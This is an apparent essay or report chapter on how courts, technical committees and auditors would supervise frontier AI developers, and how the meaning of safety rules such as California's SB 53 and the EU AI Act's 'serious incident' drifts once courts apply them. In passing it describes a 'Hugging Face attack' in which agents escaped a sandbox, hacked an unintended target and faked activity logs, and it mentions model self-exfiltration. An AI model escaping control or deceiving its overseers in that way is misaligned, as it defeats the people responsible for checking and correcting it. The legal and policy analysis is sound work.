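Later judges have tried to use experts without doing so much of the work themselves. The 2002 decree against Microsoft created a technical committee of three software specialists. The government chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for their work, and they could read its source code and question its staff. They reported to the government, which decided whether to go back to the judge. Much of their work was checking the technical documents that competitors needed to make their software work with Windows. The decree was due to end in 2007 but lasted until 2011, largely because Microsoft took so long to get those documents right.

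Judge Amit Mehta chose a similar arrangement for Google, which had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some search data and results with competitors. AI chatbots were already changing the market, and he said he was being asked to "gaze into a crystal ball", which was not "exactly a judge's forte" (quoted in HaystackID's *Google's Antitrust Verdict*).

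The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) shows how Judge Mehta tried to limit his own role that December. Google wanted the court to decide which competitors qualified to receive its data. Mehta left this to the federal and state plaintiffs, advised by a technical committee, because he was "wary of being called in as a referee to the minutiae". He still granted Google a broad right to object because both sides agreed it should have one, but he wrote that he was sceptical of their promise to bring him only the most important disputes.

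His scepticism looks justified. In June 2026 he had to consider how much Google should know about the committee, and was wary of a "battle royale", according to May (2026), in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. By August the parties were asking him to approve rules on whether the committee's staff could be made to testify and where they could work afterwards.

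The committee also took months to start. Mehta appointed its first three members on 21 January 2026, but they negotiated contracts with Google and the plaintiffs until 30 March, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). Mehta expected the set-up to take one of the judgment's six years, and competitors were unlikely to get any data before late autumn. Legal Tech Monitor's *Google, DOJ appeal remedies decision as US judge hires technical committee* (2026) reports that both sides were appealing his judgment, so the committee could be preparing to enforce terms that a higher court changes.

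Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Search Judge Mulls If Mandates Will Need More Fixes* that Mehta has wondered aloud whether new technology will force him to revise the order again. *Behavioral Antitrust Realism* discusses the danger that a judge in his position will gradually take on an open-ended regulatory role.

If a California judge ordered OpenAI to isolate its hacking tests, a committee could inspect the test machines and report to the attorney general, who would decide whether to return to court. The judge would have much less to do than Greene did. But if the committee took a year to set up, OpenAI would probably release about three more models in that time. The Google case is also an imperfect comparison because Mehta acted after a full trial and had federal and state lawyers to enforce his order. Nonprofits suing five AI developers would not have that government support.

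### What supervision costs a court

Courts can gain expertise from outsiders. *Law, Race and Education* (Oakes, 2009) describes how Judge Arthur Garrity, who had no training in running schools, relied on educational sociologists to help design a desegregation plan for Boston. The committee crafting remedies to Google's search monopoly includes a Yale professor and a technology executive (Courthouse News, *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*).

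People with this expertise often have ties to the industry. Even the advice on how to run Google's committee comes partly from companies with an interest in it. *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen et al., 2026) has a co-author who works for DuckDuckGo, a search engine that could receive Google's data. Because of such ties, the judgment bars committee members and staff from working for Google or its competitors for a year after they leave. In August the parties proposed naming Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among those competitors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). A similar rule would shrink the already small pool of specialists who could serve on an AI safety committee.

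Long supervision can also make a judge look biased. Judge Royce Lamberth spent about ten years overseeing how the US Interior Department managed money it held for Native Americans. An appeals court ruled in 2003 that he had gone too far by having a court monitor investigate the department from inside over its objections. In 2006 it removed him from the case, partly because his harsh criticism of the department made him appear biased. A judge who learned over several years that an AI developer kept hiding incidents might be right to distrust it, but could be removed from the case for saying so too strongly.

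Enforcement can also create political pressure over who becomes a judge. Greene and Mehta were federal judges, who hold office for life, but many of the current AI suits are in state courts, where judges often face elections. Campaigns and outside groups spent about $100 million on the 2025 race for one seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Elon Musk, who owns a frontier developer, and groups he supported provided more than $20 million of it. AI was not an issue in that race, but the race shows how much an AI company's owner can spend on a judicial election. If state judges began deciding which models a company could build, AI companies and their opponents would have much more reason to spend.

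### From adviser to official

An official can demand documents, while an adviser sees what the client agrees to show. The Google committee's first weeks suggest that this power matters. On 2 April the plaintiffs sent Google the committee's questions about security standards, and Google had still not answered them on 4 May. On 27 April the committee used its formal power to demand documents about Google's agreements with other search companies, and Google sent the first documents four days later. This is only weak evidence, because the two requests covered different subjects. METR and Redwood had no power to demand documents when OpenAI limited their review of the Hugging Face attack.

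A company that faces an official decision also has a stronger claim to see the evidence against it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), filed in May, describes a dispute between Google and the plaintiffs over how much Google may see of what other companies tell the committee. An AI auditor could have the same problem with employees. An engineer might tell an adviser in confidence that her team skips safety tests. But if the auditor's report could stop a model, the developer would want to know who had said so, and a court might think it fair to tell the company.

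Official auditors also owe duties to people other than the client. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court called the independent auditor of a listed company a "public watchdog", whose main loyalty is to investors and creditors. It therefore did not let the auditor withhold its working papers from the tax authorities. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might have to assume that anything it told an official auditor could reach the government, so it might tell the auditor less. The auditor would then depend more on statutory access.

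The public can also sue. Under *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California courts generally protect financial auditors from negligence claims by investors who merely read their reports. The courts treat physical injury differently. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. Someone injured by an AI system could cite *Hanberry* against the auditor that had certified it.

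Auditors who fear such suits may write defensively. Suppose an auditor would earn $5 million for approving a model and owe $500 million if the model caused an accident. An auditor that considered only money would refuse whenever it thought the chance of an accident was above 1%, however useful the model was. I expect it would more often approve the model in a report full of minor findings and standard warnings, which would protect the auditor but make a serious problem harder to find.

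Financial auditing offers a partial precedent. After Enron's collapse, Congress required auditors to report on large listed companies' internal financial controls. The audit oversight board issued a standard for this work in 2004 and replaced it in 2007, because the audits cost more than expected and took more effort than seemed necessary. Auditors probably did the extra work partly because they feared lawsuits and inspectors, though the standard itself also required a lot of work.

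A legislature could protect AI auditors from lawsuits, as the law often protects judges and the experts they appoint. The members of Google's committee signed an indemnity agreement, a promise to cover their legal costs, before they started work. But an auditor that nobody can sue has one less reason to be careful, so protecting auditors from lawsuits would make it more important to inspect them.

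### Checking the controls instead of the model

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, a practice he calls "the control of control". A hospital auditor, for example, may check that the hospital has a procedure for reviewing treatment without finding out whether patients get better. Auditors do this because they cannot examine everything, and because a procedure leaves records they can inspect. Power also argues that organisations adapt by making themselves easy to audit, so staff spend time producing records that may have little to do with doing the job well.

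To check whether an AI developer isolates its test machines, an auditor of controls would look for a written procedure, a manager responsible for it and a signature before each test, whereas an auditor who tested the isolation directly would try to reach the internet from one of the machines.

The audits Illinois requires tend towards the kind Power describes, because they cover the developer's compliance and controls but not the model's safety. TÜV Rheinland's visits to the breast implant maker PIP show how badly such audits can fail when the client is dishonest.

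Checking controls does have an advantage, however. Testing a machine one day shows little about how it will work the next, whereas a good procedure can protect every test for a year. Auditors may also have no reliable way to measure a frontier model's safety directly. The sensible approach is to test some controls directly, for example by starting an unauthorised connection to see whether the alarm sounds.

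Power's argument rests mainly on interpretation, and many of his examples come from British public services, so it does not show how often audits of controls fail. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence for direct checks, at least where what is being checked is easy to measure.

### When judges accept the controls as proof

Courts can make the same substitution. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied what happened after the United States banned discrimination at work in 1964. The law was vague about what employers had to do, and companies responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as good practice. Edelman argued that judges gradually came to see these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. She called this *legal endogeneity*, because the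 companies the law was supposed to control had helped define what counted as compliance.

In 2011, Edelman and her colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over that period to accept the mere presence of such structures as a sign of compliance. Judges did this most when the person suing had little power and when the case depended on something the judges could not observe directly.

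The second condition is worrying for AI safety because a judge cannot observe whether a frontier model is safe. The judge can see only that the developer has a safety framework, a board committee and an outside auditor, all of which the White House Accord or state law already encourages. If the auditor has checked mainly that the framework and committee exist, the judge would be relying on a report based on the developer's paperwork. California's SB 813 guards against this a little by making a recognised audit relevant to a case but not conclusive.

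The state suits may be less vulnerable than private ones, because an attorney general has far more power than an injured user. Judges can also discount a policy when someone shows them that it failed. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), the Supreme Court said that employers could cite reasonable steps against sexual harassment as part of a defence, but the city lost because it had never given its policy to the lifeguards.

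A judge could ask similar questions about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had a monitoring system, but it raised its alert only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Having the system would help OpenAI's defence, but the delay would help the plaintiff.

Some compliance structures work. In 2006, the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly published a study covering three decades at 708 American workplaces. Diversity training did little to bring women and Black employees into management, but making particular people or committees responsible for progress did much more. The companies had chosen these measures themselves, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the result.

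Nobody has done a comparable study of AI developers. There are too few of them to compare statistically, and most report only some of their incidents. A judge cannot yet know whether a safety committee makes accidents less likely. The judge would do better to ask what the committee knew about a particular test and whether it stopped the test.

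## How does the meaning of a safety rule drift once courts apply it?

A judge who decides whether a developer broke a safety rule must first decide what the rule requires, and later judges may follow that reading. Interpretive drift is a change in what a rule requires in practice while its text stays the same. This drift can make a strict rule lenient or a modest duty heavy without any legislator voting for the change.

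A court can rule on new facts without changing what a safety rule means. Suppose a law forbids any route from a test environment to the internet, and a developer connects a test machine by satellite. A judge who finds a violation is applying the old requirement to new equipment. If the judge instead decides that a route doesn't count as long as staff monitor it, the requirement has changed. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether an earlier case would come out the same way today. After the second ruling, a developer that lost last year over a monitored cable would win.

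This test requires an earlier reading for comparison, and no court has yet interpreted SB 53's reporting duty. The closest substitute is Jonathan Snow's statement that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". If a California court later held that a similar attack did meet it, developers would have to report incidents that they could leave unreported in 2026. Some people would call that drift, and others would say the court had corrected an official's mistake.

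### Five mechanisms

Vague terms get much of their meaning from the cases in which judges apply them. Under SB 53, a developer must report a model's deception if it occurs in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A judge cannot measure that increase, so she would look for facts that suggest it, such as the number of agents involved. If she ruled against OpenAI mainly because 700 agents had joined an attack, lawyers in the next case would argue about the number of agents. A developer whose five very capable agents did something more dangerous might then escape the duty to report.

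The disputes that reach judgment are also unrepresentative. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that parties tend to settle when both can predict the outcome, so judges mostly see close cases. Marc Galanter had pointed out in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that frequent litigants can bias which cases are decided. A company that expects many similar cases can settle those likely to set an unfavorable precedent and fight the rest, while an injured person with a single case usually prefers the money. AI developers are in the company's position. But an attorney general also returns to court often, and can start with the most shocking case to encourage a broad reading of the rule.

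A safety rule's meaning can drift as each court extends earlier rulings to new cases. Suppose an appeal court holds that a developer must report any agent that reaches the internet, even if it does no harm. The next court extends this to an agent that tried and failed, and a third to an agent that only wrote a plan to do so. Each step is small, but the legislature might never have accepted the last one. This kind of drift depends on appeals, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges.

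Changes in technology can make a law require less in practice even when its text and accepted meaning stay the same. The Institute for Law and AI expects more efficient training methods to produce models that fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in California's SB 53 but are more capable than today's best. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028, and SB 53 would no longer cover it.

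Finally, developers can read or rewrite their own frameworks narrowly. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, alleges that the top three developers all retreated from or found ways around their safety promises over two years. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project was about a narrow reading. Rewriting is more powerful because SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework. A company can respond to a strict court reading by removing the promise from its next version, but it has no reason to change a promise that the court reads leniently. Lenient readings are therefore likely to last longer than strict ones, even if judges issue equal numbers of each.

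### A toy model

A toy model with invented numbers shows how small shifts can add up. Suppose a developer must report any incident that scores at least 50 on a severity scale. Each court ruling moves this threshold by two points, with a 60% chance of raising it and a 40% chance of lowering it. A higher threshold suits developers because they have fewer incidents to report.

After *n* rulings, the threshold has moved up by 0.4*n* points on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of about 1.96√*n*. After 25 rulings, the average rise is 10 points, the standard deviation is 9.8, and there is an 85% chance that the threshold is above where it started.

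| Rulings | Expected shift, 60% chance of up | Standard deviation | Expected shift, 50% chance of up | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 9.8 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 40 | 19.6 | 0 | 20 |

If each ruling has a 50% chance of raising the threshold and a 50% chance of lowering it, the threshold stays the same on average. But after 25 rulings there is still about a 42% chance that it has moved at least 10 points up or down. Even neutral courts could therefore leave developers with a rule quite different from the one legislators passed.

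The table also shows that luck matters most when there are few rulings, because bias grows in proportion to the number of rulings, while the spread grows only with the square root of that number. There are few frontier developers, and in three American states only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, so early AI safety law will probably depend heavily on which cases happen to come first.

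The model treats rulings as independent, but real rulings are not. If each ruling had a 70% chance of moving the threshold in the same direction as the last, the standard deviation after 25 unbiased rulings would be about 15 points instead of 10. But the model also leaves out higher courts and legislatures, which can move the threshold back.

*The Evolution of Common Law* (2007), by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, reached a more hopeful result. The judges in its model have their own policy preferences but cannot simply ignore precedent. They can *distinguish* it, with some extra effort, by treating a new case differently because of a fact the earlier court did not consider. For example, if a precedent made every escape from a sandbox reportable, a judge who found that too strict could exempt escapes that the developer stopped within a minute. A later judge with the opposite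 preference could limit the exemption to escapes that reached nobody else's computers.

Each judge adds a relevant fact, so the law becomes more precise, and opposing biases tend to cancel out. Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that legal change is beneficial on average even when judges follow personal agendas, though the law may not reach the best possible rule.

Judges in the toy model only move the threshold and never add a fact to the rule, which is closer to overruling a precedent than to distinguishing it. In a companion paper, *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), Gennaioli and Shleifer found that overruling produces unstable rules that rarely settle at an efficient level. The hopeful result also requires a steady supply of cases and judges with differing views, and AI safety law may have neither for years.

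### "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's drafters originally wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, legislators added rules for general-purpose models but did not adapt the definition of a "serious incident". That definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. It easily covers a faulty medical device but is hard to apply to a model that breaks into a software company's servers.

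The examples of a serious cybersecurity breach in the Commission's guidelines include "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters", which means copying a model's weights out of a secure environment. The Institute for Law and AI points out that "self" implies that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The case for reporting an attack like the one on Hugging Face therefore depends partly on that prefix, though the guidelines do not bind courts.

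It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model on 9 July, two days before the break-in. The definition covers harm that an incident "directly or indirectly" leads to, so the institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole attack within the reporting duty. Without Sol, it would have been much less clear that the duty applied.

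The EU courts consider a provision's purpose and context as well as its wording, so they might well accept the Commission's reading. But developers are already acting on their own readings. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack, and it has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suspects that legal uncertainty is part of the reason. If companies don't report such incidents for several years and nobody objects, the narrow reading could become normal practice before any judge considers it.

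### "Supply chain risk" in the Anthropic cases

In 2026, two American courts considered whether Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" to the Department of Defense, and they reached opposite results. The department had excluded the company under two procurement statutes. According to Lawfare, there was no case law on either statute when the dispute began, so both courts had little precedent to guide them.

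| | California court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose acts create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Last verb in the list of harmful acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Does the act need a hostile purpose? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won, 27 August | Government won 2–1, 25 September |

In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin held that the first statute is "directed at covert acts or hacks" and does not cover a supplier's open position on contract terms. In support, she cited a 2010 Senate report that described the danger as counterfeit parts and malicious code. She reasoned that the statute would hardly limit the department if stubbornness in negotiations were enough to make a supplier an adversary.

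The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied more on the ordinary meaning of words. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "deny" to mean only "to decline to grant or allow". A company that trains its model to refuse some requests denies a function in that sense, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, used similar methods along with the statute's legislative history and concluded that Congress was concerned with deceptive acts by hostile people.

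Judges often interpret a general word at the end of a list by looking at the words before it, but this list doesn't settle whether the general word requires a hostile purpose. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" suggest that it does, but people can "extract data" for many reasons.

The majority said the two results can coexist because "adversary" implies malice and "any person" does not, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The courts also emphasised different facts. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the department's systems, so the limits were purely contractual. The appeals court stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested.

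These first readings of procurement laws show how drift can begin. Congress wrote one statute with malicious code in mind, and a court has now applied a similar one to a product whose maker openly trains it to refuse some requests. Future courts may start from that ruling rather than from the events that worried Congress. Because these are early rulings on procurement laws, however, they do not show drift over time or bind a court that applies a safety law.

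A judge applying SB 53 would face a similar choice. The act refers to a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to "subvert" its developer's controls. The judge could consider only what the model did and find that faked activity logs were enough. But if the judge thought the words required a hostile purpose, the court would need evidence of that purpose, which even the developer might be unable to supply.

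The Washington ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the panel's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier objects that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe a different threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

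The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show that a panel's reading can be short-lived.

### "Exceeds authorized access" in the computer crime law

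The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows what can happen when no higher court settles what a phrase means for decades. The act makes it a federal crime to obtain information by exceeding one's authorised access to a computer. Congress adopted that wording in 1986, when few people used a networked computer at work. It defined exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain".

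Appeals courts disagreed about whether someone violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by looking up permitted information for a forbidden reason. In 2010 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, upheld the conviction of a Social Security employee who had looked up women's records for personal reasons. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that approach because it could turn employees who checked sports scores at work into criminals. The same conduct could therefore be a federal crime in Georgia but not in California. The broad reading also covered more people as they did more online. In 2008 a jury convicted a woman after prosecutors argued that she had accessed MySpace illegally by breaking its terms of service, though the judge later threw out the verdict.

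The Supreme Court settled the main question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), 35 years after Congress wrote the phrase. A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason did not matter. The majority and the dissent argued at length over the word "so". In a footnote, the court left open the new question of whether only technical barriers limit a person's access or whether contracts and policies can too.

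State courts could split over the meaning of AI safety law in the same way, and the split could last as long as the laws do. New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, but each state's highest court has the final say on what its own statute means, and the US Supreme Court generally cannot impose a common reading. A "critical safety incident" could therefore mean one thing in California and another in New York.

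### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to prepare a "detailed statement" before major actions that significantly affect the environment. The duty is mainly to investigate and disclose, so an agency can approve a harmful project if it has described the harm properly.

In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court required agencies to comply strictly with the National Environmental Policy Act and judges to check that they did. Lower courts then decided which alternatives and indirect effects an agency had to discuss in its environmental impact statement. By 2020, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality had found that a final statement averaged more than 600 pages and that the process took about four and a half years.

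Lawsuits tended to make statements longer because opponents of a project sued over what a statement left out, and nobody sued because one was too long. This is the bias in the toy model, and it came more from which disputes reached court than from judges' preferences. Agencies won most of these cases, but even winning took years, so they wrote longer statements to discourage the next suit. The council's detailed 1978 regulations and the growing complexity of large projects also contributed.

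The Supreme Court cut back the duty in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had prepared a statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a basin in Utah. An appeals court overturned the approval, partly because the board had not fully examined the effects of extra drilling at one end of the journey and refining at the other. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, complained that courts had turned a "legislative acorn" into a "judicial oak". He held that the board did not have to analyse those separate projects and that courts should give agencies substantial deference.

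The Supreme Court had read the act narrowly since the 1970s, and said in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that it requires agencies to follow a process, not to reach a particular result. Lower courts still demanded more, because the Supreme Court reviews very few of their decisions. A high court's general statements may therefore do little to stop drift in cases it never hears. Supporters of the broader duty can also argue that *Seven County* was itself drift. Three of the eight justices agreed with the result, but on narrower grounds.

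SB 53 is largely a disclosure law too, so its duties could grow similarly. If the attorney general won a case because a framework had left out a danger, every large developer would have reason to add pages on that danger and others like it. The growth should be slower than under NEPA, where any group with standing could sue. Longer frameworks don't necessarily make models safer, and they can make the important promises harder to find.

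### The case for some drift

Drift can also keep an old rule useful. The legal scholar William Eskridge argued in *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation* (1987) that judges should consider a statute's present context as well as its text and its authors' intentions. He would normally let clear, recent text decide a case, but would give present circumstances more weight as a statute ages and its authors' assumptions fail.

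One of Eskridge's main examples is *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade racial discrimination at work, and a white worker used it to challenge a training programme that reserved half its places for Black workers. The Supreme Court upheld the programme, largely because Congress had wanted to open jobs that employers had long closed to Black people. The dissenters thought the majority had ignored the act's wording. Eskridge defended the result as an adaptation to a problem that had proved harder than Congress expected in 1964.

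His argument is stronger for AI, because the technology can make a statute out of date within a year or two. If the EU courts held that a "serious incident" requires physical damage, developers could leave unreported some of the attacks that regulators most need to know about. Including those attacks would change what developers have to report, but it would better serve the purpose of the reporting duty. The voluntary code for frontier models likewise calls purposive interpretation "particularly important" because AI is developing so rapidly.

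One serious objection is that a developer that followed the accepted reading could face a penalty if a court later adopted a different one. Another is that a statute's purpose can be a poor guide to what legislators agreed on, since they often give up part of that purpose to get a law passed. New York's legislators, for example, dropped a duty to have safeguards against "unreasonable risk" from the RAISE Act. A judge who used the act's general concern with safety to restore that duty would undo what the legislators agreed on.

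Eskridge's approach is therefore most convincing where legislators overlooked a problem and much less convincing where they considered a duty and rejected it. For example, legislators seem to have overlooked cyberattacks by models when they left the EU definition unchanged.

### How auditors' readings drift

Auditors must interpret rules too, but their reasons may stay in their working papers. A court's published opinion gives its reasons, and a later court that disagrees has to explain why. Anyone who read the opinions could see that courts were split over "exceeds authorized access", whereas two auditors could apply opposite readings of an AI safety rule for years without either knowing.

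In Illinois, one auditor might treat a skipped test as a "material" deviation from a developer's framework and another might not. The public would see summaries and redacted reports, which might not show that the two auditors used different standards.

Private practice can change what a legal term means, as it did with "material" in financial auditing. Under American securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Over time, many companies and auditors adopted a rule of thumb that an error below 5% was usually immaterial. They used a percentage because it was easier to apply than the legal test, which no court had replaced. In 1999 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission warned in Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 that nobody could rely on the 5% figure alone, because a small error can hide a loss or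 help managers earn a bonus.

An auditor can also get used to a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and described a "normalization of deviance". Engineers had seen damage to the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights, and each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable to them. An AI auditor that excused a late alarm because no harm followed could find it awkward to object to the same delay the next year, especially if the developer could point to the earlier report.

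Commercial pressure would usually push an auditor to interpret a rule leniently, since a developer will complain about a strict interpretation but not a generous one. In Gujarat, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit, though the limit itself never changed.

Annual auditors have one advantage over courts, because they examine ordinary years as well as disasters. Their understanding of a rule therefore does not depend on which disputes the parties failed to settle, and they may notice long before anyone sues that a requirement no longer fits the technology. But unless they publish their reasoning, other auditors cannot learn from it, and a court may later interpret the same rule without knowing how auditors have applied it.

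## What can limit or correct that drift?

Legislators can limit drift by writing laws that leave less to interpret, and they can arrange for someone to correct a court's reading afterwards. California may soon try both. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the reporting duty to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the recommendations, published on 18 November, the state would set baseline safety standards itself and require companies to report more incidents, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can propose bills when they return on 7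 December.

### Definitions tied to observable events

A drafter can replace a vague term with an event a developer can observe. The Institute for Law and AI proposes this for SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The current definition relies heavily on "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The table applies the current and proposed wording to the Hugging Face attack.

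| Subject | SB 53 now | Covered? | Proposed | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No | Any unauthorised access to unreleased weights | No sign of any |
| Escape from control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No | A model circumvents its developer's controls | Yes, agents left the sandbox |
| Cyberattack | Only if a catastrophic risk causes harm | No | Any autonomous cyberattack by a model | Yes |
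| Deception | Must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Unclear | Enough if it circumvents controls | Probably, agents faked logs |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Unclear | Any foundation model of a frontier developer | Yes |

The proposed wording would have left Jonathan Snow much less to decide when he said the attack fell below the threshold. It also puts the report before the investigation, which is a better order. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer often cannot know whether an incident shows greater risk until someone investigates, and the report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

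The November recommendations would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. For the Hugging Face attack, that would have moved the due date from 4 August to 22 July. A shorter deadline does not help if the developer never notices the incident, so the institute would require "reasonable" detection procedures, and courts would have to decide what is reasonable.

The other new terms need interpreting too. Because OpenAI told its agents to hack a test target, a lawyer could argue that their attack on a different target was not fully "autonomous". A model that tries to open a blocked website and fails may not have circumvented anything. These questions are narrower than whether an event increased the risk of catastrophe, and engineers can often answer them from records.

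The main drawback is the number of reports. If one agent run in a million bypassed a control, a developer making 50 million runs a week would have to send the state 50 reports a week, and officials could miss the serious ones. Arnold and Llerena would keep the basic report short, let companies combine some reports, and apply the heavier disclosure duties only to a narrower set of incidents.

A list of events will also miss some dangers, so the Institute for Law and AI adds near misses and anything else the developer thinks bears materially on public safety, health or national security. It argues that this creates little uncertainty, because a company knows its own opinion. But the attorney general would have to prove what the company believed, so the catch-all would work best against a developer whose staff had written their worries down.

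One line in a statute can prevent a dispute. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", according to AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The EU definition of a serious incident has no such line, so lawyers there must ask whether stolen code counts as harm to property.

Precise definitions are the most exposed to changes in technology. Even Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which defends SB 53's limited scope, accepts that a fixed computing threshold can drift away from the abilities it was meant to capture. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who must report. The required review does not cover "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk", which determine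 what they must report. The European Commission can change the EU's computing threshold without a new statute, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

### Purpose clauses and worked examples

Judges can use a purpose clause to see what a statute is for, especially when technology produces a case nobody foresaw. According to SB 53's findings, prompt reporting keeps public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". A judge could cite this when deciding whether the Hugging Face attack demonstrated increased risk, since the legislature evidently wanted early warnings. But a judge can't use a statement of purpose to delete "causing death or bodily injury" from another category of reportable incident. The findings also mention avoiding burdens on smaller companies, so a small developer could cite them in favour of a narrow reading.

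Disability law offers some evidence that judges respond to an explicit purpose clause. The US Supreme Court read "disability" narrowly in *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999) and *Toyota v. Williams* (2002). In 2008 Congress amended the Americans with Disabilities Act, rejected both decisions by name and told courts to read the term broadly. The law professor Stephen Befort (2013) found that when employers asked judges to end a case early because the worker had no disability, they succeeded about 74% of the time under the old text and 46% under the new one.

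Congress changed parts of the definition at the same time, so the purpose clause was not solely responsible for the improvement. Employers also began to win more often on a different question, whether the worker was qualified for the job. Correcting one term may therefore move the dispute to another.

Drafters can also put worked examples in the statute. The Indian Penal Code of 1860 followed many of its sections with short "illustrations" that described an act and stated whether it was a crime. In *Mahomed Syedol Ariffin v. Yeoh Ooi Gark* (1916), which concerned an evidence law with similar illustrations, the Privy Council in London held that judges should accept the illustrations as a guide to the text whenever they can.

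California could add two examples to SB 53. In the first, an agent leaves a sealed test environment and enters another company's server, and the developer must report it even if nothing is damaged. In the second, an agent tries to reach the internet but is blocked, and the developer need not report it. Courts ruling case by case could not then extend the duty to cover the second incident or narrow it to exclude the first. On the toy model's severity scale, examples at 60 and 40 would keep the reporting threshold between those points however many rulings followed.

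Examples go out of date, however, and a developer will argue that anything unlike the original example falls outside the rule. Legislators who agree on a vague phrase may also disagree about the examples, because the phrase let each of them imagine a different result.

### Safe harbours

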